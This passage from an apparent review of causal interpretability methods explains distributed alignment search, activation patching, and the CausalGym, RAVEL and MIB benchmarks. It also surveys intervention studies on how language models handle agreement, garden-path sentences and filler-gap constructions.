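### Why single neurons are often the wrong unit

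These experiments replaced whole activations of 768 numbers, which contain much more than one variable. One refinement is to swap only some of the numbers (neurons), but nothing in training forces a network to give each variable its own neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, demonstrate the problem with a network of two neurons. It receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to say whether both are true. Its neurons compute

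$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and the output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the network represents each input separately and then combines them. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), replacing the first input's value should change the answer to "true". The neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Swapping the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and swapping the second gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94. Both sums are below 1.8, so the answer stays "false", and the hypothesis appears to fail.

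But the network does represent the first input separately. Apart from rounding, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ always equals x₁. The first input lies along a direction tilted 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis, and the second lies at right angles to it. Swapping the value along the first direction gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds to 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

Experiments are needed to find out how often real language models mix variables across neurons. Geiger and colleagues' general theory works for neurons, directions or whole components, and they leave the question of which units are useful to be settled by experiment. Searching over directions is safer than assuming the units are neurons, since a single neuron is also a direction.

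### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same 2023 paper introduced, finds the direction by gradient descent. In its simplest form, it learns one vector **a** of length 1. If **b** and **s** are the activations for the base and the source, the intervention replaces **b** with

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \big((\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{a}) - (\mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{a})\big)\,\mathbf{a}$$

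The products **s** · **a** and **b** · **a** measure how far each activation extends along **a**. The formula adds a multiple of **a** to **b** so that the result extends as far along **a** as **s** does.

Take **b** = (3, 1), **s** = (−1, −2) and **a** = (0.6, 0.8). Then **b** · **a** = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 and **s** · **a** = −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2. The difference is −4.8, so

$$\mathbf{b}' = (3, 1) - 4.8 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, -2.84)$$

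The new activation has the source's value along **a**, since 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.8 × 2.84 = −2.2. It keeps its original value, −1.8, along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). Both numbers in the activation have changed, but only because the component along **a** changed. The length of **a** matters because **a** appears twice in the formula. Using (3, 4), which points the same way but has length 5, would make the change 25 times too large.

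To find **a**, DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it to make the source's answer as probable as possible after the intervention. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the loss is

$$\min_{\mathbf{a}} \; - \sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p_{\mathbf{a}}(y_s \mid b, s)$$

where y_s is the word that fits the source and p_**a** is the network's probability after an intervention along **a**. With a singular base and a plural source, y_s is "are". If the network gives "are" a probability of 0.5 after the swap, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. The network's own weights stay frozen, so training changes only the direction of the swap.

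A linear probe also yields a direction, but its training ignores what later layers do. Lasri and colleagues found that a probe could decode grammatical number in BERT along directions that had little effect on agreement. DAS training doesn't favor such directions, because swapping along them would barely lower the loss. But DAS may find a way to control the output that the network doesn't normally use, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that success is weaker evidence when the alignment map is more flexible.

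The full method can handle several variables at once. It learns a rotation of the whole activation, assigns a block of the rotated dimensions to each variable, swaps the relevant blocks and rotates back. Dimensions that belong to no variable keep their base values. In the original version, the researcher must choose the layer and the size of each block. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the block sizes along with the rotation.

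### Activation patching and erasure

Activation patching swaps a whole component, such as an attention head's output or the residual stream at one position, and requires no training. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model continues with "Paris", and the base prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". A researcher copies one activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether "Paris" becomes more probable. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the information is.

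Activation patching has several other names. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats distributed alignment search (DAS) as patching in a transformed basis.

The activations from the numerical example show how patching and DAS differ, and how both differ from erasure, which removes the component along **a**:

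| Operation | New activation | Value along **a** | Value along the perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | −1.8 |
| Erasure | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | −1.8 |
| Activation patching | (−1, −2) | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| DAS | (0.12, −2.84) | −2.2 | −1.8 |

Patching also replaces the perpendicular component. If the source is "The pilots near the senators", a patch at the subject copies in everything the network has computed there about pilots, as well as the plural. The verb may well change to "are", but the experiment doesn't show which part of the activation was responsible. DAS can test whether a single direction is enough. Patching has the advantage that it isn't trained to produce an effect, so a large effect is harder to attribute to the method.

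The hypothesis predicts only that erasure will make the network worse at agreement, but it predicts the particular answer the network will give after an interchange intervention. That answer may even be wrong for the sentence, such as "are" after "The author near the senators". Random damage is unlikely to produce that answer reliably and also leave the verb unchanged when the base and source have the same number.

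Geiger and colleagues make the same point formally. The causal model for an erasure experiment needs only a binary variable for whether the concept has been erased. It has no variable for the concept's values, so the experiment can test whether a network uses the concept but not how.

### What DAS found that neuron swaps missed

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task that psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, and the correct output is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. So the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). The network they trained solved the task perfectly.

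So do several different small causal models. One first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another works this out only for the first pair and leaves the rest to the final step. A third keeps only the identity of the first object and does everything else at the end. Since all three always give the right answer, the network's accuracy can't show which one describes it. Their best IIAs can:

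| Intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 60% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 55% | 54% |

Anyone who tested only groups of neurons would have concluded that the network does not clearly represent whether a pair matches. These figures come from the data used to train the rotations, so they show how well an alignment can fit those pairs but not how well it generalises.

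A network could also store both objects in a pair and compare them later. To test this, the experimenters looked for a smaller part holding the first object's identity within the part of the activation that DAS had assigned to the first pair. The best IIA was 51%, about what guessing would give. The network seems to have computed whether the objects matched and then discarded the objects.

The same check gave a different result for BERT on the negation dataset. DAS reached an IIA of 100% in layer 9 for a small causal model whose two variables were the relation between the changed words and the presence of "not". This is far better than the 2020 experiment, which found groups of at most 98 examples, although the two experiments looked at different locations. But the part of the activation that seemed to hold the relation could be split almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into one part for each word's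 identity. BERT had apparently stored the two words there without yet computing their relation. A causal model can therefore reach a perfect IIA even when what looks like one variable is really several simpler ones, and researchers can detect this only by testing the simpler variables too.

### When the accuracy is neither high nor low

An intermediate IIA is harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. DAS found the final answer almost perfectly at the last position, as expected, but it also found the answer at an earlier position, with an IIA of about 78%.

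To interpret the 78%, Li and colleagues linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions had the predicted result, then looked for large groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The 2020 search for consistent groups used a similar idea. One group consisted mainly of inputs where A and B were not both true. Among those inputs, the answer equals C, so a location that tracks only C passes every test for the answer. Swaps failed between this group and the inputs where A and B were both true. When they added "A and B" to the small model as a separate variable, DAS found it almost perfectly at another location.

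The same ambiguity can arise with agreement. An IIA of 80% for the subject's number might mean that the swap fails unpredictably in a fifth of the pairs. Or the swap might work whenever the subject is the first noun and fail in sentences like "Near the senators, the author is waiting". In that case, the network is probably tracking the first noun.

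## CausalGym and later benchmarks of causal methods

The first experiments with distributed alignment search (DAS) used a logic puzzle and one dataset about negation. They didn't show whether DAS beats simpler ways of finding a direction, such as training a probe, or whether it works on the grammar that psycholinguists test. Arora and colleagues built CausalGym in 2024 to compare these methods on the same sentences. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2024, the main conference in computational linguistics.

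### From test suites to templates

An interchange intervention needs two inputs that call for different next words. CausalGym therefore needs pairs like "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which can both begin a grammatical sentence but call for "is" and "are" respectively. BLiMP's pairs don't work for this because they match a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. In "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", everything before the last word is identical, so copying an activation from one run to the other changes nothing.

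SyntaxGym is closer to this. Its item about the author and the senators has four versions, two of them grammatical. Arora and colleagues kept those two and gave them the same distractor, so that only the subject's number differs.

SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per suite, too few to train a method and then test it on new sentences. But all the items in a suite divide into the same regions, so each region can serve as a slot in a template. The template can combine parts of "The author near the senators" and "The guard behind the managers" to produce "The author behind the managers". To make a pair, a program puts a singular subject in one sentence and a plural subject in the other, then fills the remaining slots with the same words in both. Arora and colleagues removed by hand any options that would have produced doubtful English.

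The original SyntaxGym has 33 suites. Two of them, on center embedding, yielded no suitable pairs, and six on reflexives like "himself" became three. With a new task on gender ("John walked because he", "Jane walked because she"), that makes 29 tasks in five groups:

| Group | Tasks | Example | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | The guard / guards behind the managers | is / are |
| Licensing | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown | any / some |
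| Garden paths | 6 | While the students dressed, the comedian / While the students dressed the comedian | was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | While the lawyers lost the plans / The lawyers lost the plans | they / full stop |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / what the uncle grabbed | him / full stop |

"Gross syntactic state" means whether the sentence still needs a main clause. For each task, the program samples 200 pairs and uses each in both directions, which gives 400 training examples. Another 50 pairs give 100 test examples, which share no sentences with the training set. Since a tokenizer may split corresponding words differently, the swaps take place at the last token of each region.

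### The log odds-ratio

CausalGym measures how far an intervention moves the model from the base answer to the source answer. If p is the model's ordinary probability and p* its probability after the intervention, the log odds-ratio is

$$\ln\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

where y_b is the word that fits the base b and y_s the word that fits the source s. Suppose that after "The author near the senators" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.03. After the swap, "is" has 0.05 and "are" has 0.20. The model preferred "is" by 10 to 1 and now prefers "are" by 4 to 1, so the log odds-ratio is ln(10 × 4) = ln 40, or about 3.7. A swap with no effect scores zero.

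A score of 3.7 doesn't guarantee that the answer changes. If a model originally gave "is" 1,000 times the probability of "are", it would still give "is" 25 times the probability after the swap. The measure also leaves out the probabilities of all other words. If the swap had damaged the model so badly that the probability of "is" fell to 0.00005 and that of "are" to 0.0002, the score would still be 3.7.

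To score a method on a whole task, Arora and colleagues find a direction for every layer and region and average the log odds-ratio over the test examples. They then take the best region's score in each layer and average these scores over the layers. If a three-layer model's best scores are 5 at "author" in the first layer, 3 at "author" in the second and 4 at "senators" in the third, the overall score is 4. Information that affects the answer has to pass through the residual stream at every layer, so a good method should find it in each one. Luck in choosing the best region adds very little to the score, since a random direction scores only 0.01 in the largest model.

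### Seven ways to choose a direction

All seven methods supply a single direction, and the intervention is always the one from DAS, which gives the base activation the source's value along that direction. The methods differ in how they choose it. The table gives their average scores over the 29 tasks for the largest model, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Method | Direction | Log odds-ratio |
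|---|---|---|
| DAS | The one whose swap makes the source's answer most probable | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | The weights of a classifier for the two classes, such as singular and plural | 3.42 |
| Difference-in-means | From the average activation of one class to that of the other | 2.91 |
| k-means | Between the centres of two clusters, found without labels | 1.87 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The one along which the activations vary most | 1.81 |
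| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Difference-in-means, corrected for how the activations vary within classes | 0.27 |
| Random | A random vector | 0.01 |

DAS also scored highest on average in each of the eight smaller Pythia models, down to 14 million parameters. LDA did little better than chance in all of them, although, like the probe, it chooses a direction that separates the two classes. So a direction can be good for telling singular from plural and still be nearly useless for changing the verb. The probe's score also depends on how it is trained. In the 70-million-parameter model, penalizing large weights raised it from 1.72 to 2.70.

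However, the scores for DAS look too good. Arora and colleagues also tried ordinary activation patching, which copies the source's whole activation at one position, and it scored 4.20. At the last layer and the last position, patching makes the model predict exactly what it predicts for the source sentence, so a much higher score means pushing the model further than the source sentence would. In one of the tasks with "ever", DAS scored 15.05 and patching 6.91, which means DAS changed the odds by a factor of 3.4 million and patching by a factor of 1,000.

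An even clearer case is a filler-gap task that puts four short clauses, such as "the mother said" and "the cop thinks", between "I know what" and "your friend sent". The next word should be a full stop rather than "him". The 6.9-billion-parameter model is right 52% of the time, which is about chance. Patching and the probe both score 0.32, while DAS scores 4.44 even though the model hardly distinguishes the two sentences to begin with.

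### Correcting for flexibility

DAS is the only one of the seven methods whose training uses the model's predictions. To see how much of its success comes from this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang devised for probes. They replaced the answers with "dog" and "give", so in the gender task, for example, the method has to make the model predict "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". Nothing in English connects a man's name with "dog", so a large effect must come from the method's flexibility. They compute selectivity, the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the one on the control task, at each location before choosing the best region.

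This changes the ranking. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the probe has a selectivity of 3.79, difference-in-means 2.85 and DAS 2.48. DAS was more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models, and in the largest of those by just 0.01. (For larger models, Arora and colleagues report the better of two probes with different settings, but at 6.9 billion parameters the worse one still gets 3.27.)

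The averages hide large differences between constructions. Grouping the results for the same model gives:

| Group | Patching | Probe | DAS | Selectivity of probe | Selectivity of DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Licensing | 4.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Garden paths | 3.4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Gross syntactic state | 3.9 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
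| Long-distance dependencies | 4.1 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

For agreement, all three methods have about the same effect. Swapping only the activation's value along the probe's direction has nearly as much effect as copying the entire activation. This is good evidence that these models encode the subject's number along a single direction and that an ordinary probe can find it. For garden paths and gross syntactic state, the probe's direction has only about half the effect of patching, so it misses much of what the model uses. DAS is more selective there, though its raw scores are still about three times those of patching.

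Selectivity can be higher than the raw score because a method can score below zero on the control task. The probe scores 4.53 on the task "What the young man did was" (next word "make") versus "What the young man ate was" (next word "for"), but its selectivity is 10.39. This is probably because the control task uses "give" as an arbitrary label, but "What the young man did was give" is grammatical, so a swap that works on the real task changes the probability of "give" in the wrong direction for the control task. This inflates the probe's average, but the probe still leads without the two tasks of this type, averaging 3.3 to DAS's 2.5.

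More seriously, the control task doesn't test the probe the way it tests DAS. The words change but the two classes stay the same, so the probe finds the same direction as before, and its control score measures only how that direction affects "dog" and "give". DAS instead trains a new direction for the new words. Its high control scores show that it could have found an artificial way to produce the right answers on the real task, but not that it did. Selectivity is therefore a good reason to distrust the size of the effects that DAS finds, and a weaker reason to think that its directions are worse than the probe's.

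### How two mechanisms develop in training

Pythia's developers released copies of each model from many points in its training. Arora and colleagues used these checkpoints to study how the one-billion-parameter model learns two of the harder constructions.

One is the licensing of "any". After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the next word can be "any", but after "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed" it should be "some". In the fully trained model, the information about "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to "landed" in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict the next word. Lasri and colleagues found something similar for agreement in BERT, where most of the information about the subject's number reached the verb through other words.

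The route was simpler early in training. At step 1,000, swaps had an effect only at the first word (in every layer but the last) and at "landed". By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the effect at the first word had shrunk to the early layers. "That" became part of the route at step 3,000.

The other construction is a filler-gap dependency. "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of" is a complete sentence, but if "that" replaces "who", it needs another word at the end, such as "him". At step 2,000, swaps had an effect at "who", at the "the" that follows it and at the final "of". Swaps at "forged" began to have an effect only after step 10,000.

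In both cases, the model first learned to send the information almost directly to where it was needed, and added intermediate stops later. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns these mechanisms in discrete stages rather than gradually. They relied mainly on DAS, which is a concern because DAS found effects at every checkpoint, even before training. But the probe, which is trained without using the model's predictions, gave largely the same results as DAS about which positions mattered most in each layer.

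It is harder to tell how abrupt the stages are, because a position that has no effect at step 1,000 and a strong one at step 2,000 could have gained it gradually in between. Both case studies also come from a single model, and all the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, so another order might produce different stages. Researchers have continued this line of work with different tools. In a July 2026 study cited in the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut track how linguistic representations emerge and consolidate during training.

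### Limits of the sentences and models

All the sentences in CausalGym are in English, and the largest model first tested on them is small and old by current standards. Each method in CausalGym can change only one direction at a time. Arora and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that every feature they test has two values. However, languages with richer agreement might need more than two classes, and the results for garden paths suggest that one direction isn't always enough.

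The templates also fail to separate some grammatical features from simpler cues. In all four NPI tasks, the negative word is the first word of the sentence, and "no" appears nowhere else. A direction that records whether "no" has occurred would therefore work as well as one that records whether the negation applies to "any". Sentences that begin "The bill that no senator likes" would distinguish the two, and earlier networks failed on such sentences. Similarly, in the subject-verb agreement tasks, the subject is always the first noun. CausalGym can therefore identify a direction that controls the verb, but it can't always show which grammatical notion that direction represents.

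### RAVEL: changing one fact and keeping the others

The log odds-ratio measures how much a method changes an answer, but not whether it changes anything else. A swap that turned "author" into "senators" in every respect would score as well as one that only made it plural. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can avoid such side effects, using facts instead of grammar.

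RAVEL covers five types of entity, including cities (3,552), verbs (986) and Nobel laureates (928). Each entity has several attributes, which for a city are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. To test whether a method has found where a model stores a city's continent, RAVEL runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the model's internal state that the method identified with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the method is right, the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", while the same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

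The share of answers that change as they should is the Cause score, and the share of other answers that stay the same is the Isolation score. RAVEL averages them:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation})$$

A method that copied everything about Tokyo might get 100% for Cause but 0% for Isolation. A method that did nothing would get the opposite. Both would average 50%, so a score near 50% may be worthless.

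Some attributes may be impossible to separate completely. A city's country determines its continent, for example, so a model might not store the continent independently. Huang and colleagues point out that this would itself be a finding about the model. But a low score can therefore result from either a poor method or a wrong hypothesis, and only comparing methods on the same model and attribute can help to tell which.

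They compared probes, PCA, DAS, sparse autoencoders, and a method that picks out individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The one in this experiment had 16,384 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. An SAE learns its features without labels. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, but they still have to find out which features matter for, say, continents. The rewriting also loses some of the original activation, even if nobody changes a feature.

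On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the best method was a new version of DAS trained to change the chosen attribute while preserving the others. This result is more convincing than the raw scores in CausalGym because a direction that just makes the model give the source's answer would score lower on Isolation. The tests also use cities or prompts that were absent from training.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) draws a similar distinction between completeness, which is how thoroughly an intervention changes the intended property, and selectivity, which is how little it changes others. Selectivity here is close to RAVEL's Isolation and unrelated to the "dog" and "give" test. All the methods compared traded one against the other. The overall measure is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either is low. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a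 selectivity of 0.3 gets 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. An intervention that does nothing gets zero, which is a sensible change from the 0.5 that an ordinary average would give it.

### MIB: components and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), covers a wider range of tasks and has two separate tracks. It uses four tasks, none of them about grammar in the narrow sense:

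- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt
- answering school science questions

Its five models are GPT-2, versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and a model whose mechanism the researchers know in advance.

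In the circuit localization track, a method has to find the smallest set of attention heads, MLP blocks and connections that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers call such a set a circuit. To test one, they patch everything outside it with activations from a different input and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. If m is that preference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

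where "nothing" means that every component has been patched. With preferences of 5 for the circuit, 6 for the whole model and 1 for nothing, faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. The benchmark computes it for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model.

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if the rest of the model makes the right answer less likely. MIB therefore uses two scores. One measures how strongly a circuit favours the right answer, and the other measures how closely it matches the whole model, including the model's weaknesses. The second would be more useful to a psycholinguist interested in a model's agreement errors.

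Testing every connection by patching it is slow, so attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each patch would matter. It was among the best approaches. On the sentence about Mary and John, the best baseline circuits for GPT-2 differed from the whole model by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.75 for randomly chosen circuits. So these methods find the components that matter for this task, but they don't show what those components compute.

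The causal variable localization track addresses that. A method receives a small causal model, such as one with a variable for the digit carried in an addition, and has to find the part of the activation that plays the variable's role. This track also includes the cities from RAVEL. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The table shows averages over the layers of Llama 3.1, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report them. For neurons and SAE features, the method learns which ones to swap:

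| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 53% | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| City's country | 47% | 53% | 50% | 58% |
| City's language | 47% | 58% | 55% | 63% |
| Carried digit in addition | 35% | 47% | 38% | 54% |
| Position of the right option | 46% | 66% | 58% | 77% |
| Letter of the right option | 77% | 86% | 80% | 94% |

DAS performs best throughout. SAE features do worse than plain neurons for every variable, including in Gemma 2. *MIB* concludes only that SAE features are no better than neurons, which is the safer reading because the differences on Gemma are sometimes a single point. Even so, this is a poor result for a method meant mainly to find more meaningful units than neurons.

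The comparison favours DAS because DAS trains on what the test measures, while an SAE learns its features before anyone has chosen a variable. An SAE may still be useful for discovering variables nobody has thought of. But DAS or a probe looks like the better choice for testing a hypothesis a linguist already has, such as whether the model stores the subject's number.

Even in the best layer, DAS reaches only 65% accuracy for the carried digit, and this failure is again hard to interpret. Llama may carry digits in a way that a linear method can't isolate, or it may add numbers without computing a separate carry.

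### A shared task and more flexible methods

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, held a competition on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit track. One averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Both teams matched or beat the earlier methods in most of the tests they entered, but Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure.

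Only one team entered the causal variable track. Its two methods add a non-linear step to DAS, so that during training they can combine directions in ways a rotation can't. On Llama 3.1, the simpler method raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. It didn't help with the carried digit, where it scored 53% and ordinary DAS scored 54%. The more complex method, which adds a small neural network, did about as well as the simpler one on the cities.

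These are large gains on a test that already penalises side effects. But Arad and colleagues warn that a method that is flexible enough may find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They ask for more controls before concluding that the new methods have isolated something real. Hewitt and Liang raised the same worry about probes in 2019, and CausalGym's "dog" and "give" task is an obvious control to try.

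## Intervention experiments on grammatical constructions

Linguists care more about what causal methods reveal inside a particular model than about which method scores best. Some of the earliest detailed results concern subject-verb agreement.

### Agreement

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took an LSTM trained on Wikipedia and switched off its 1,300 units one at a time. Two units mattered far more than the rest when a noun stood between the subject and the verb. Switching off unit 988 reduced accuracy only for singular subjects, from 87% to 54% on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets". Switching off unit 776 reduced it only for plural subjects, from 92% to 48% on sentences like "The boys near the car greet".

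To carry "singular" from "boy" to "greets", a unit has to keep its content unchanged when the network reads "cars". An LSTM unit has a forget gate that controls how much old content it keeps and an input gate that controls how much new content it adds. Lakretz and colleagues found another unit, 1150, whose activity builds up between the subject and its verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb separates them. While unit 1150 is active, its unusually strong connections to the two number units hold those units' forget gates open and their input gates shut.

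The network also had ten units that simply tracked the number of the latest noun. The long-distance units were nearly always right, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, so some errors may come from interference between the two systems. If so, a network can have a working agreement mechanism and still make the mistake in "the key to the cabinets are". (In the sentences that Lakretz and colleagues generated for the agreement tests, the subject is always the first noun, so the number units may store the first noun's number. Unit 1150 is better evidence of sensitivity to structure.)

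Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied transformers, mainly GPT-2. They set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had if the subject's number were different, and measured how much the model's preference between the two verb forms changed. When the verb came straight after the subject, the effects of the most influential neurons grew from layer to layer. When even one adverb separated them, as in "The kids gently admire", the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers, with another peak at the first layer, and fell to zero by the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent.

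A simpler explanation may be that a single mechanism produces both patterns. GPT-2 predicts a verb adjacent to the subject at the subject's own position. If the influential neurons are at that position, they can affect this prediction right up to the last layer. They can affect a later verb only if attention in the remaining layers moves the information to where GPT-2 predicts that verb.

They also checked which neurons mattered for each sentence type. Types that a linguist would call similar shared more neurons, but this comparison uses the layer where the overlap best matched that expectation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units in newer and larger models.

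### Grammatical features across languages

A multilingual model could represent "plural" once for all its languages or separately for each. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3, which was trained mostly on English text, and Aya 23, which was designed for 23 languages. For each language, the researchers trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense, and selected the 32 autoencoder features with the most influence on each probe.

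Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential features for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so a model doesn't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to develop shared features. Switching off every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%.

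These results show what the probes depend on, which may differ from what the model depends on. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore had the model translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set a single feature to a multiple of its normal maximum. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. But they had to tune the setting for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a strong effect on the probes also had little effect on the text. The experiment is good evidence that one feature can control the same concept in several languages, but it doesn't show how much the model relies on that feature without intervention.

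### Both readings of a garden-path sentence

Surprisal can't show whether a model represents one reading of a garden-path sentence or both. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the features behind each reading, mainly in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. When a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill", a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause. Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders and attribution patching to find the features that most affected the choice between these continuations.

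Hanna and Mueller found 65 features for sentences of this type and inspected all of them by hand. Most just detected particular words, including one that was active only on "the", a word that should not favour either reading. Some features in the later layers, however, marked subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses. Hanna and Mueller turned up the subject features at "bill", switched off the object features there, and moved the activity of the clause-end features from "bill" to "signed". The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

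In unmodified runs, features for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences. A probe for grammatical links also gave both structures a moderate probability. So the model seems to keep both readings available, with more weight on one. This held for the sentences about the politician and for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long". Hanna and Mueller left out the type with "The girl fed the lamb", which slows people down most, because the model gave a low probability to both of the words they used to tell the two readings apart.

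They then asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 follow-up questions like "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". People often get these wrong. Gemma was right 71% or 83% of the time, depending on the sentence type, but the features that had shaped its predictions in the middle of the sentence had almost no effect on its answers. At most 0.2% of the features behind the answers were shared with the earlier task, and many simply made "Yes" a more likely answer.

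The feature circuits are too incomplete to show that the model loses its analysis of the sentence. In Pythia, their faithfulness is 0.20 for one sentence type and 3.48 for the other, when it should be close to 1. The successful interventions show that the syntactic features affect the model's choice, but the circuits leave out much of what determines it.

### Do filler-gap constructions share a mechanism?

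Many linguists analyse questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalisation (moving a phrase to the front, as in "The bagel, I liked") as the same kind of dependency, despite their different appearance. If a model has learned what they have in common, a direction that controls the gap in some of them should also work in the others. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested this on seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each construction has a version with a filler and a version without one, which call for different next words:

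| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked [.] | I know that the man liked [him] | 308 |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked [.] | I wonder if the man liked [him] | (same 308) |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like [?] | Did the man like [him] | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked [was] | The boy and the man liked [him] | 504 |
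| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked [.] | It was clear that the man liked [the boy] | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked [was] | That the man liked [it] | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked [.] | Actually, the man liked [the boy] | 6 |

The last column gives the number of examples in a corpus of 16,622 English sentences from the web. The count does not separate the two kinds of embedded question.

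They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh. In a cleft, for example, the intervention should make the model predict a full stop after "It was clear that the man liked". One control was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other contrasted verbs like "ran" and "liked", which have the same likely next words as the filler-gap sentences but no filler.

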